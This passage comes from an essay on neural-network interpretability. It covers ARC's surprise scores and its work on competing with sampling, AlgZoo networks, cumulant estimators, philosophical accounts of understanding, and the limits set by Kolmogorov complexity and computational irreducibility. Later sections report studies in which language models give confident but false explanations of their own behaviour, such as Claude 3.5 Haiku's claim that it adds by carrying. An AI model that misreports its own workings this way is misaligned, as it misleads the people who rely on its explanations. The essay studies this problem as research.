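| The final OR, the NOTs and the other gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOTs is half the solution, but noticing it lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit, so the score is a poor guide to how close someone is to an explanation. Using the score is also different from looking for the shortest description of what the circuit does. That description is "always TRUE", which predicts every output but doesn't explain why this circuit's gates produce it.

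ARC's rule is to stop looking for a better explanation when the score matches the number of bits of selection needed to make the circuit. If coin tosses had decided every gate and every NOT, about one circuit in 8.4 million (2^23) would have had this pattern, so making one takes 23 bits of selection. The best explanation also scores 23. ARC had built the bottom half by negating a random top half, so barring a fluke there was no other pattern to find.

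Training selects a network's weights. If only one in 2^40 random settings worked as well as the trained ones, training would have supplied 40 bits of optimisation. ARC says that people fully understand a network's performance when they have an explanation whose total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network. If their explanation of this network had a total surprise of 100 bits, they would be treating as coincidence something that training brought about for a reason. This standard also allows for memorised facts, since a lookup table is a good enough explanation if no other has a lower total surprise.

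### Competing with random samples

Another measure is how closely an explanation lets us estimate a network's true accuracy with a given amount of computing. The estimate has to be mechanistic, meaning that we deduce it from the network's structure instead of generalising from test runs. It can be very crude. If a network has to pick one of ten positions, we might guess before looking inside that it is right 10 per cent of the time.

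The obvious alternative is to run the network on N random inputs and count the right answers. If the true accuracy is p, the average squared error of this method is p(1 − p)/N. For a network that is 95.3 per cent accurate, 10,000 samples give an average squared error of about 0.0000045, or a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. Halving the typical error requires four times as many samples.

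ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) made doing better than this the organisation's goal and introduced the matching sampling principle. This is roughly the conjecture that, for any computing budget, some mechanistic method has an average squared error no larger than sampling's, though the method may need advice about the network's structure. Hilton, in *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, presents the principle as a formal definition for mechanistic interpretability. Like Dirac's criterion, it requires people to foresee the characteristics of a solution without solving the equation, but it adds a way to check whether they have done so efficiently.

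The definition depends on the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not clearly defined. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 personal account by one of its researchers, offers a working rule, which is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. Its example is estimating the share of whole numbers below 2^30 that have an even number of prime factors. If 520 of 1,000 tested numbers do, sampling gives an estimate of 52 per cent. A mechanistic method might start by assuming that the share is half and that each number's result is independent of the others. The tests found 20 more such numbers than expected, which corrects the estimate by only 20 in about a billion, so it stays at practically 50 per cent. If the assumptions are wrong, this estimate could be terrible. ARC is betting that there would then be a reason for the error, which somebody could find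 and build into the method.

### Ten, 32 and 432 parameters

ARC applied both measures to the networks in AlgZoo, which it released in January 2026. These networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. In the family that ARC has studied most, each network takes a sequence of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest.

The smallest of these that ARC describes has ten parameters and reads two numbers. Unlike the version that researchers later built by hand, the trained one makes a mistake about once in 13,000 pairs. ARC's explanation treats each pair as a point on a plane. Because σ either leaves a number alone or replaces it with zero, the plane divides into wedges, and within each wedge the difference between the two outputs is:

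a0x0 − a1x1

Here a0 and a1 are positive numbers that change from one to the next of the six wedges. In four wedges, the network answers correctly because the appropriate one of a0 and a1 is larger. The line x0 = x1 runs through the other two, where a0 and a1 would have to be equal for every answer to be right. They differ by about 1 part in 2,048 (2^11), so the network switches its answer along a line slightly off the true one and gets the pairs between the two lines wrong. Those pairs take up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or roughly one part in 13,000. The test inputs are spread evenly in all directions, so this is also the error rate, and it is very close to the rate ARC measured.

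Getting this figure took a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. The explanation has a surprise of about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for checking the signs of the ten weights, and whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1
- 4 bits for checking which of a0 and a1 is larger in four of the wedges
- 22 bits for finding that a0 and a1 agree to 1 part in 2^11 in the other two, at 11 bits each

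The estimate is nearly exact, so almost no surprise remains. ARC thinks training plausibly supplied about 40 bits too, because it probably had to bring a0 and a1 that close together. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

Checking one wedge at a time would not work for much deeper networks, because the number of wedges grows exponentially with the number of steps. The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks, and the resulting method was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, though it is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one. The analysis enabled researchers to build an improved version by hand that is 99.99 per cent accurate.

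The method breaks down on a network with 432 parameters. This network has 16 units, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC's researchers worked out what five of the units do. These units approximately track the largest number so far, and what the largest would be if one recent number were left out. In the sequence 2, 7, 5, leaving out the 2 or the 5 gives a maximum of 7, but leaving out the 7 gives 5. The maximum that differs from the others gives both the position of the largest number and the value of the second largest. The researchers used this idea to build a network with 22 units that is 99 per cent accurate.

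That doesn't explain the trained network. Most of the other 11 units have many strong connections, and the researchers could not match most of the trained units to those in their own version. Their descriptions of the five units are approximate, and they did not work out how the errors affect the answers. So they had several correct facts about the network but no good estimate of its accuracy. ARC said it would consider matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough, and it challenged others to do so. Because one estimate might be close by luck, a method has to match sampling on average over many similar networks. ARC suggests making these by adding random noise to the weights, which takes little compute, or by retraining the network from different random starting points, which is better but takes more.

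One reader who took up the challenge soon found that a simple formula closely predicts the activations of four units from the largest number so far, the second largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the activations follow a spiral as the network reads on, and that the angle along it indicates a position in the sequence. A smaller correction depends on whether the largest number comes before or after the second largest. The same reader found that the network is always right when every input except the two largest is set to zero, which suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the other eight inputs.

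This is good progress by the standards of most circuit research, but it did not meet ARC's. ARC's researchers asked whether the second reader could use the account to estimate accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights rather than observing them in test runs. The reader then worked out which units are active at each step, which makes long stretches of the calculation linear and much easier to analyse. This describes the activations better, but it does not estimate how often they lead to the wrong answer.

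### Networks that nobody trained

The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. In the ARC paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied stacks of ordinary layers with random weights. They wanted to use the weights of a particular network to estimate its average output over random inputs.

For a single unit, we can calculate the average output without running any inputs. Suppose the unit has weights of 3 and 4, and its inputs are two independent numbers drawn from the standard bell curve. The weighted sum then follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the unit sets negative sums to zero, its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.995. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.03.

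After the first layer, the activations no longer follow a bell curve, and units are correlated with one another. Wu and colleagues therefore summarise the activations with numbers called cumulants, which they pass from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones measure how much activations vary, individually and together, and higher-order ones measure how far their distribution departs from a bell curve. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K as the layer width n grows.

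The researchers proved that for a fixed number of layers, and a suitably small target error, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to n. The proof covers only certain smooth activation rules, but the experiments used the usual rule of replacing negatives with zero. In networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions were around 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times with four. With eight, they started to do worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. (These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current programs also spend a lot of time on other steps.)

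The advantage is especially large for rare events. With N samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero when an event's probability is below 1/N. Using as much computing as 5,695 samples would take, the new method estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/5,695 with a relative error of less than 30 per cent. This matters to ARC, which hopes to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic that never happens in tests.

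Trained networks are harder to handle because the method's guarantees rely on random weights, and training makes the weights work together. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, it worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates became less reliable once the weights were no longer random. They suggest treating a trained network's weights as a structured part plus a random part, and think finding the structured part will probably require a record of the training. The method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, and there isn't one for the questions people send to a chatbot.

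There is also less to understand in a random network, since it has no task and no mechanism for performing one. Beating sampling there mainly shows that someone can handle the absence of structure well. That is still useful, because unstructured errors ruined the shortest compact proofs, and trained networks presumably have them too. But it doesn't show that anyone can find the structure in a trained network. In his 2026 account, ARC's researcher wrote that they did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of that kind, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". The public contest ARC has launched with the company AIcrowd is also about random networks.

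### Objections to the scores

Surprise depends on what we compare the network with. Noticing the final OR in the logic circuit takes 1 bit only because we assumed that OR and AND are equally likely. If three quarters of all gates were ORs, the final OR would take 0.42 bits, but each of the seven mixed pairs would have a probability of 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375 and take 1.42 bits. The same explanation of the same circuit would then score about 25.3 bits instead of 23. ARC's researchers call the set of things that could have been there instead the reference class. They accept that the choice of this class is somewhat arbitrary and say they have not solved the problem.

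This may matter less than it seems for the verdict of full understanding. Circuits with this pattern are also rarer in the new reference class by the same amount, so the bits of selection rise to 25.3 as well. The comparison stays fair as long as both figures use the same class. But a score such as "40 bits" means little on its own, and we can't compare it with another network's score unless the two use comparable classes.

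A more practical problem is that nobody knows how many bits of optimisation went into a network. ARC knew the figure for the logic circuit because it had built the circuit. For the ten-parameter network, it argued only that 40 bits was plausible. The weights set a loose upper limit, which for ten weights stored at the common size of 32 bits each is 320 bits. We therefore couldn't tell whether an explanation that scored 100 bits was complete or missed most of what training did. Comparing an estimate with sampling avoids this problem, because it requires only the true accuracy and the amount of computation used. This is a good reason to prefer it, although an estimate that beats sampling could still leave some structure unexplained.

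David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that explanation quality can be scored without first deciding which facts need explaining. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* (2025), he points out that a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing inside the network explains those events. He also imagines a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has learned no theory connecting the two. A score that rewards simplicity would be higher for an explanation of the model that derives both facts from gravity, even though the model doesn't contain that theory.

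Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, replied to Matolcsi in 2026 that ARC now expects to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation. For example, it should be possible to deduce how much losing its queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning against a given opponent, more accurately than by playing a set of games. Only facts about the input data would be taken as given, preferably simple ones, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack", rather than the claim that a certain model always behaves well, which is about as complicated as the model itself. This makes the goal clearer and easier to test, but ARC's results don't yet support such confidence, since it could not give this kind of explanation for a network with 432 parameters.

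The scores also give little information about single outputs. An estimate that a network is right 95.3 per cent of the time doesn't identify the inputs it gets wrong, and two networks with the same accuracy may fail on different inputs. Compact proofs are somewhat better, because they establish that the network is right about particular inputs and then count them, but proving an answer right doesn't explain what produced it.

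Surprise accounting can make a good explanation look worse than none if we apply it to a single output. When the logic circuit outputs TRUE for one input, the surprise without any explanation is 1 bit. The output is perfectly explained by the two halves being negations of each other, but this explanation itself has 23 bits of surprise, so it reduces the total only when applied to more than 23 inputs. Comparing with sampling doesn't help either, since a single run of a network already gives its exact output for that input.

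The best reply is that the work of explaining a model can be spread over many questions. Christiano hopes for one large explanation that helps to answer many of them, with a little extra information for very specific ones. Researchers could then estimate narrower quantities than overall accuracy, such as how often the 432-parameter network is wrong when the largest number comes last. Wu and colleagues' results on rare events suggest that such estimates can be efficient, at least for random networks. But a narrower question covers fewer inputs, so the work is spread less widely, and someone who wants to know why a model gave one patient the wrong dose is asking about a single input.

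## Must a person be able to grasp the explanation?

ARC's scores don't depend on whether anyone can follow the explanation. A layer of 256 units has 32,896 second-order cumulants and about 2.8 million third-order ones. A program can use these to estimate a network's average output, but no person could keep them all in mind. ARC describes its aim as mechanistic but perhaps not as "interpretability".

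Whether that is a defect depends on a distinction between explanation and understanding. There are facts about what a network's output depends on, whether or not anyone has worked them out. Understanding those facts is an achievement that one person may manage and another may not. Hempel thought understanding too subjective to matter much in the philosophy of science. Several more recent philosophers give it a central place but disagree about what it requires.

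### Skill, knowledge and useful falsehoods

Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, draws on three of their accounts. Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand something by means of a theory they can work with, which means they must be able to recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. This is close to Dirac's criterion, but de Regt adds that it depends on the scientists' skills and background knowledge, so the same equations may meet this criterion for an experienced physicist but not for a student. A black box that predicted every observation perfectly would not count as a scientific theory, because its users could not see how it arrived at its predictions.

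Kareem Khalifa holds that understanding why something happens means knowing a good explanation of it. The explanation has to be at least approximately true, so someone with a false one doesn't understand, however skilfully they use it.

Catherine Elgin disagrees. She thinks a model with false assumptions can be "true enough" for a purpose and can give people real understanding. For example, the usual calculation of the speed of water from a leaking tank assumes a fluid without friction, though every ordinary fluid has some. A defender of Khalifa can reply that the person who does this calculation knows something true, namely that friction makes little difference to the speed at the hole.

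Explanations of networks are full of such simplifications. The three-step account of how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary" leaves out the backup heads and the role of position, but it helped researchers find a kind of passage on which the model makes mistakes. Elgin could accept the account as it stands, while Khalifa would presumably want it labelled as an approximation. Either way, anyone using a simplification needs to know where it stops working. For example, the claim that ARC's ten-parameter network keeps the smaller number it has read gives the right choice for every pair of numbers, but misleads anyone who relies on it for three numbers.

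Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, treats understanding as an ability. People who understand something can control it, predict what it will do, or answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The more questions they can answer, and the more varied the questions, the deeper their understanding. A practical advantage of this account is that we can test whether someone has the ability.

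### Understanding a subject without knowing why

What philosophers call explanatory understanding, or understanding why, is about a single matter, such as why GPT-2 small outputs "Mary". Objectual understanding is about a whole subject, such as rivers. It requires knowing about the subject and grasping how its parts are connected, but the connections may be merely statistical. Someone who knows how the spacing of bends varies with a river's width understands rivers to some degree, even without knowing why rivers bend.

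Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, apply this distinction to a common practice in science. Researchers train a model to predict something, such as a disease, and then use a post-hoc method, which analyses a finished model, to find out what its predictions depend on. They hope to learn about the disease. Their reasoning runs along a chain:

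phenomenon ← model ← explanation

Researchers can check the first link by comparing the model's predictions with what happens, and the second by comparing the explanation with the model. Oh and Jin argue that neither check shows whether the model works in the same way as the phenomenon, even if both links are perfect. For example, even if a language model and a schoolchild gave the same answer to every sum, and we had a perfectly faithful account of the circles the model uses to add, it would be a mistake to conclude that the child uses circles too.

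Oh and Jin conclude that such methods can support at most objectual understanding of the phenomenon. The methods suggest hypotheses about it, but these still need support from outside the chain, such as established theory or experiments on the phenomenon itself.

This conclusion is only about the disease. Oh and Jin accept that an account of a network's circuits is informative about the network. A post-hoc explanation may therefore give us explanatory understanding of the model but little insight into why people fall ill.

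### Better predictions from a worse explanation

Chirimuuta's main case is a device that lets people move a robotic arm with signals from their brains. Electrodes record the activity of neurons in the motor cortex, and a program called a decoder works out the intended movement. For nearly three decades, researchers used a simple decoder that assigns each neuron a preferred direction and adds up these directions, weighting each by how fast the neuron fires. Suppose a neuron whose preferred direction is down fires 40 times a second, one whose preferred direction is left fires 15 times, and the rest are silent. The decoder adds 40 steps down and 15 steps left, so the arm moves down and about 21 degrees to the left.

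Anyone can see, without calculating, that more firing from the second neuron would turn the movement further left. But the decoder is based on false assumptions about how neurons behave. Typical neurons don't respond to direction exactly as assumed, and their preferred directions are not evenly spread.

A later decoder, a recurrent neural network, let users reach their targets sooner than an improved decoder of the simple kind did. But its builders could not describe in advance how its output would change with the firing of the neurons. Chirimuuta finds the same pattern in research on vision. Networks predicted how cells in the retina would respond to films they had not been trained on. One network trained only on films of random flicker predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well, where simpler models had failed.

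Scientists can use these networks to answer one kind of what-if question, about how a cell would respond to a different image, but not to explain why the cell computes this function and not another. Chirimuuta concludes that in this kind of research scientists can predict without understanding. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* gives a similar example from astronomy, in which a transformer trained on simulated orbits could predict the movements of planets but had not learned the laws behind them.

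Chirimuuta expects the trade-off to be permanent. Even if someone wrote out the function a network had learned, it would be nonlinear and have far more terms than the older models, so scientists still couldn't see its consequences at a glance. That is plausible as a comparison with very simple models, but a long formula may only need a better description. For example, networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every possible frequency until a researcher reordered the numbers, and then a few frequencies were enough.

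Understanding does not always bring accurate predictions either. We can understand why eddies form behind a cylinder, and why nobody can forecast a particular eddy for long. If a random number decides whether Claude's next poem about bees mentions clover or lavender, someone who knew every mechanism in Claude might still be unable to say which it would be. But they could work out how likely each word was and what would change the odds. Prediction is therefore good evidence of understanding only when the outcome is predictable and the prediction comes from knowing what the outcome depends on.

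### How does a zipper work?

People usually judge whether they understand something by whether they feel that they do. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how reliable this feeling is. They taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, they then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them. Afterwards they answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

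The participants rated their initial knowledge again as they went along. Ylikoski reports that the ratings dropped sharply across several studies, and that many people were shocked by how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this effect the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants' ratings were much more accurate for facts such as the names of capital cities, for the plots of films, and for procedures such as cooking pasta.

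They suggested several causes. People can see many of an object's parts, so they think they already know things they would have to look at the object to work out. They may know that brakes stop a car and assume they know how brakes work. People also seldom have to give explanations, and find it hard to tell when one is complete. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that the question "How does this work?" often means "How do I use this?" Someone who is good at getting useful answers from a chatbot may therefore feel that they understand the chatbot.

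A later experiment complicates the interpretation. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 327 people to rate twice how well they understood six devices. Between the ratings, some explained one of the devices and others copied out a description of a room.

| What the rating is about | First rating | Second rating | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The device the person explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
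| The other five devices | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| All six, for people who explained nothing | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |

About half of the drop therefore came from rating the same thing twice. The rest looks like a general loss of confidence, since trying to explain a zipper also lowered people's ratings for helicopters. The same happened when the list included snow, earthquakes and trade with China. So the size of the drop does not measure how much someone has discovered about the gaps in their knowledge of one device. The drop still shows that the first rating was a poor guide, because people changed it without learning anything new about most of the devices.

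Ylikoski hypothesizes that scientists have the same illusion, and his reasons apply well to research on neural networks. Rozenblit and Keil's participants could compare their explanations with an expert's, but researchers who study a trained network usually have no correct answer to look up. Scientists also rely on colleagues whose work they are not competent to judge, and their own feeling of understanding doesn't help them judge what someone else understands.

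People can misjudge explanations of models in the same way. In 2020 Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether five kinds of explanation helped people predict what a model would do. They found clear improvements in only a few cases, and people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Hase and Bansal's test needs no feeling of understanding. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out a version for language models, in which a predictor P guesses a model's answer to an altered question, first without an explanation and then with one:

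first guess = P(x, y, x′)

second guess = P(x, y, e, x′)

Here x is the original input, y is the model's answer to it, x′ is the altered input and e is the explanation. If guesses made with e are right more often than guesses made without it, the explanation is useful for prediction.

Suppose a text states that Ana is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl. A model correctly answers that Ana is the tallest, and the explanation is that it always picks the first name in the text. The question is then changed to who is the shortest. Most people would expect the model to answer "Carl", but people given the explanation would expect "Ana". If the model does answer "Ana", the explanation has helped them foresee a mistake. Predictions made without the explanation are needed for comparison, because people can often predict a good model's answers just by knowing the right ones.

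The predictor can be a person or another model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both to test models' explanations of their own answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses five language models as predictors, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The predictors read two Qwen models' explanations of their own unusual behaviour or mistakes, then predicted what those models would do with altered inputs. The original Qwen models' explanations did not improve predictions compared with the transcript alone. After the Qwen models received additional training, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse.

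The paper attributes the harm to explanations that were confident and specific but often wrong. If, to use invented figures, following the explanations gives the right prediction 65 per cent of the time, a predictor that scores 55 per cent alone will do better by following them, and one that scores 80 per cent alone will do worse. The benefit of an explanation therefore depends on who uses it, and a weak predictor's improvement does not show that the explanation is true.

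A false explanation can help any reader predict what a network will do. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it adds by carrying the 1 is false, but a reader who believed it would expect correct answers to other sums and would usually be right. A prediction test can expose the mistake only if it includes cases where carrying and the network's actual method give different results, such as sums done after a researcher has changed one of the network's two internal paths for addition. A complete list of weights is perfectly faithful but would not help a human reader. Prediction tests measure how useful an explanation is to a particular reader, so they cannot replace the tests of mechanism.

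They still protect well against false confidence, especially if people write down their predictions before they run the model. For the same reason, *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends preregistration, in which scientists commit to a plan or prediction in advance.

### When only a machine can hold it

If a model can read an explanation and predict better because of it, perhaps no person needs to grasp it. Mathematicians faced a similar issue with the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. If some maps needed a fifth colour, one of them would be the smallest. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that this smallest map would have to contain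 at least one of them. The computer then checked, for every arrangement, that a map containing it could not be the smallest, so no map needs a fifth colour.

A person can follow this plan in a few minutes, but nobody can take in all the checks. Many mathematicians were uneasy about the proof, partly because they could not verify it by hand and partly because it gave them little idea why four colours are enough. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner put the proof into a form that a general proof-checking program could verify. This made the theorem more certain but did not make the reason for it easier to grasp.

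There is a good case for accepting explanations of this kind. It would be odd if the limit of what a person can hold in mind were also the limit of what explains a network. *The Flatland Fallacy* argues similarly that psychology's results should not depend on the limits of the researchers' own minds. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, expects AI systems to investigate things too complicated for unaided human science. Scientists already rely on more than what they each understand. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, suggests that their understanding may be nearly as coarse and full of gaps as everyone else's, and that science succeeds because they have learned to make good use of the understanding available.

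De Regt would say that an explanation nobody can work with gives nobody understanding, which is true by definition on his account. Chirimuuta adds that understanding may be worth having for its own sake, even when a less intelligible model is more useful.

A more practical objection is that people need some way to tell whether a machine's explanation is correct, because a fluent explanation can be wrong. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models do two tasks, improving the performance of computer programs and choosing settings for training other models. When the language models could observe little of what determined the result, their actions often worked but their explanations of why were wrong. When they could observe much more, they often found the real problem but failed to fix it. Their explanations were coherent in both cases.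 The study covered only these two tasks, and the explanations were about programs and training, not the models' own activations, but the warning applies to any explanation that a language model writes.

Appel and Haken's proof and Gross and colleagues' compact proofs are easier to trust than ARC's estimates, because a simple program can check every step. Researchers can compare ARC's estimates with random samples when an event is common enough to appear in the samples. For a catastrophe too rare to appear in any test, they would have to trust the method because it had worked elsewhere. They would need to understand the method well, even if they could not grasp the explanation it produced for a particular network.

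An explanation that only a machine can process can be a real explanation of a network if it passes the same tests as any other. The people who own the machine don't necessarily understand the network, but they can ask the machine about one thing at a time. If a model has recommended the wrong dose of a medicine, a doctor might ask the machine whether the model would have got the dose right with the patient's weight in kilograms instead of pounds. The answer is short enough to grasp, and the doctor can check it by converting the weight and running the model again.

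## Could some behaviour have no explanation simpler than the network itself?

An explanation can be too long for anyone to hold in mind and still be much shorter than the network it explains. Gyges predicts that some future systems won't allow even that. If a system is as optimised as possible, with nothing wasted, then "the map and the territory are the same size", and the only correct explanation of anything it does is the entire system. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

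1. Training tends to find the simplest solution to a problem, so better optimised networks contain less waste.
2. A network with no waste has no description shorter than itself.
3. A correct explanation of anything the network does has to include a full description of the network.
4. Nobody can hold a full description of a large network in mind.
5. So nobody can understand anything that a large, fully optimised network does.

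### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Lillicrap and Kording had reached a similar conclusion in 2019 by thinking about tasks. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows such a list for Go, although people have long tried to teach the game in instruction books. Lillicrap and Kording think the rules for playing Go well are heavy-tailed, meaning that after someone learns any small number of them, the rest still make a large difference.

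Suppose, with invented numbers, that a game has a million rules of thumb. If each rule removes half the mistakes left by the earlier ones, ten rules remove 99.9 per cent of them. If the kth rule instead removes a number of mistakes proportional to 1/k, the best thousand rules remove 52 per cent of the mistakes, and removing 90 per cent takes about 237,000 rules.

Much knowledge of the world seems to be like this. Adults know that children and clowns often hold balloons, and that balloons are red in a famous song. No general principle implies these facts, so a network can get them right only by storing them. Lillicrap and Kording therefore think that the training code can be short while the trained network has no compact description. They also doubt that a simplified model would be adequate. We can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are all alike and soon lose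 any trace of their past, but each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. Lillicrap and Kording suggest looking for a proof that a trained network is beyond understanding, but they don't claim to have one.

### Strings with no shorter description

The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov gave "no shorter description" an exact meaning in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints the string and stops. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most a fixed amount, the size of a program that translates between the two languages. A very short program can print a million 1s or the first million binary digits of π. For the results of a million coin tosses, the shortest program is usually about as long as the list of results.

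We can show by counting that most strings are like the coin tosses. There are 2^n strings of n bits. Shortening one of them by ten bits or more takes a program of at most n − 10 bits, and the number of such programs is at most:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−10) = 2^(n−9) − 1

Each program prints at most one string, so the share of n-bit strings that can be shortened by at least ten bits is less than 2^(n−9)/2^n, or 1 in 512. For at least twenty bits, the share is less than 1 in 524,288.

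The shortest program that does a task cannot be compressed much further. Call that program p. If a much shorter program q could print p, then a program that runs q and then runs its output would also do the task and would be shorter than p, which is impossible. A network with no useless weights may still be much longer than the shortest program for its task, so this argument does not show that the network cannot be shortened.

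Nobody could prove that a network with billions of bits of weights has reached this limit, because of a result that Gregory Chaitin published in the 1970s. Suppose that someone could prove, from a short and reliable list of axioms, that a certain string has a complexity of over a million bits. A short program could then go through all possible proofs from those axioms until it found a proof that some string is this complex, and print that string. That program would be much shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the proof. The same reasoning applies to the network, although somebody might still refute Gyges's prediction by finding a much shorter description of it.

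### Short programs that explain nothing

Trained weights are also not coin tosses. A training program computes them from the data and some random numbers, so their complexity is at most:

length of training code + length of data + length of random numbers + a constant

Nanda and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 113. A few lines of code can generate the training data, and a short seed can generate the random numbers, so a small program could reproduce every weight of such a network. That program would be a very short description of the network, but it would not explain how the network adds.

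Go is a similar case. AlphaGo Zero, a system from 2017, learned by playing against itself, so its weights follow from the rules of Go, the training code and some random numbers. An even shorter program could play perfectly by trying every possible continuation to the end of the game and choosing the best move, though it would never finish in practice. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so Go is simple by that measure. Lillicrap and Kording's argument holds only if no description of good play is both short and quick to use. This is plausible for Go, but the evidence is that people have failed to find one.

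The formula is less of a problem for their argument about language models. A large language model's training text usually takes up more space than its weights, so the formula's limit is too high to show that the weights have a short description.

### Running it to find out

Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which he introduced in the 1980s, concerns time rather than length. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no way to work out its result in many fewer steps than the process itself takes.

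Wolfram's examples are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change together at every step. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Over two steps, the cell's own starting value cancels out, so the result depends only on the cells two places to its left and right. After 1,024 steps, it depends only on the two starting cells 1,024 places away, so we can find it by comparing those two instead of calculating about a million intermediate cells. Rule 30 is just as easy to state. If a cell and its right neighbour are both 0, the cell takes its left neighbour's value; otherwise, it takes the opposite value. Wolfram knew of no shortcut for this rule. In 2019 he offered a prize to anyone who could settle whether finding the middle cell of the nth row takes at least about n steps of work.

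The philosopher Mark Bedau used a similar idea in 1997 to define weak emergence. A property of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the system's parts and their rules, but we can derive it only by simulating the system. A language model's output of the word "clover" would be weakly emergent if nobody could derive it without running the model. No one, however skilled, could then meet Dirac's criterion for that output.

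Mathematicians have proved that some systems have no general shortcut. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single method can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Matthew Cook later proved that Rule 110, another of Wolfram's rules, can run any program, so no single method can answer every question about its eventual behaviour. Both proofs rely on processes that may run forever. A single pass through a language model takes a fixed number of steps, so the proofs don't show that its outputs are irreducible.

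Irreducible processes may also have predictable features. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that some of these rules, including one that can run any program, become predictable if we describe the cells coarsely, in blocks. Even if we have to run a process to find out its result, we may be able to explain the result afterwards. For example, researchers didn't have to predict the line about the starving rabbit to discover that suppressing the "rabbit" features changed it.

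### How hard is it to find a circuit?

A short explanation may exist but take too long to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this problem for multi-layer perceptrons, which are stacks of ordinary layers without attention. They treated a circuit as a set of single units. Their basic problem is to find, for a given network, input and size limit, a set of units within the limit that gives the network's output when all the other units are removed.

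Trying every set of units is impractical. A network of 100 units has about 1.3 × 10^30 sets, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need 40 trillion years. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. We can check a proposed circuit quickly, but if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can always find one in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

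They proved results for these problems:

| Problem | What someone has to find | For known inputs | For all possible inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficient circuit | A small set of units that gives the output by itself | NP-complete | Σp2-complete |
| Ablation | A small set whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Clamping | A small set that changes the output when held at a given value | NP-complete | NP-hard |
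| Patching | A small set that produces another input's output when given that input's activations | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Necessary circuit | A small set that overlaps with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Robustness | Whether the output survives the removal of any few units from a chosen group | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Gnostic neurons | Units that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another | Quick to solve | Open |

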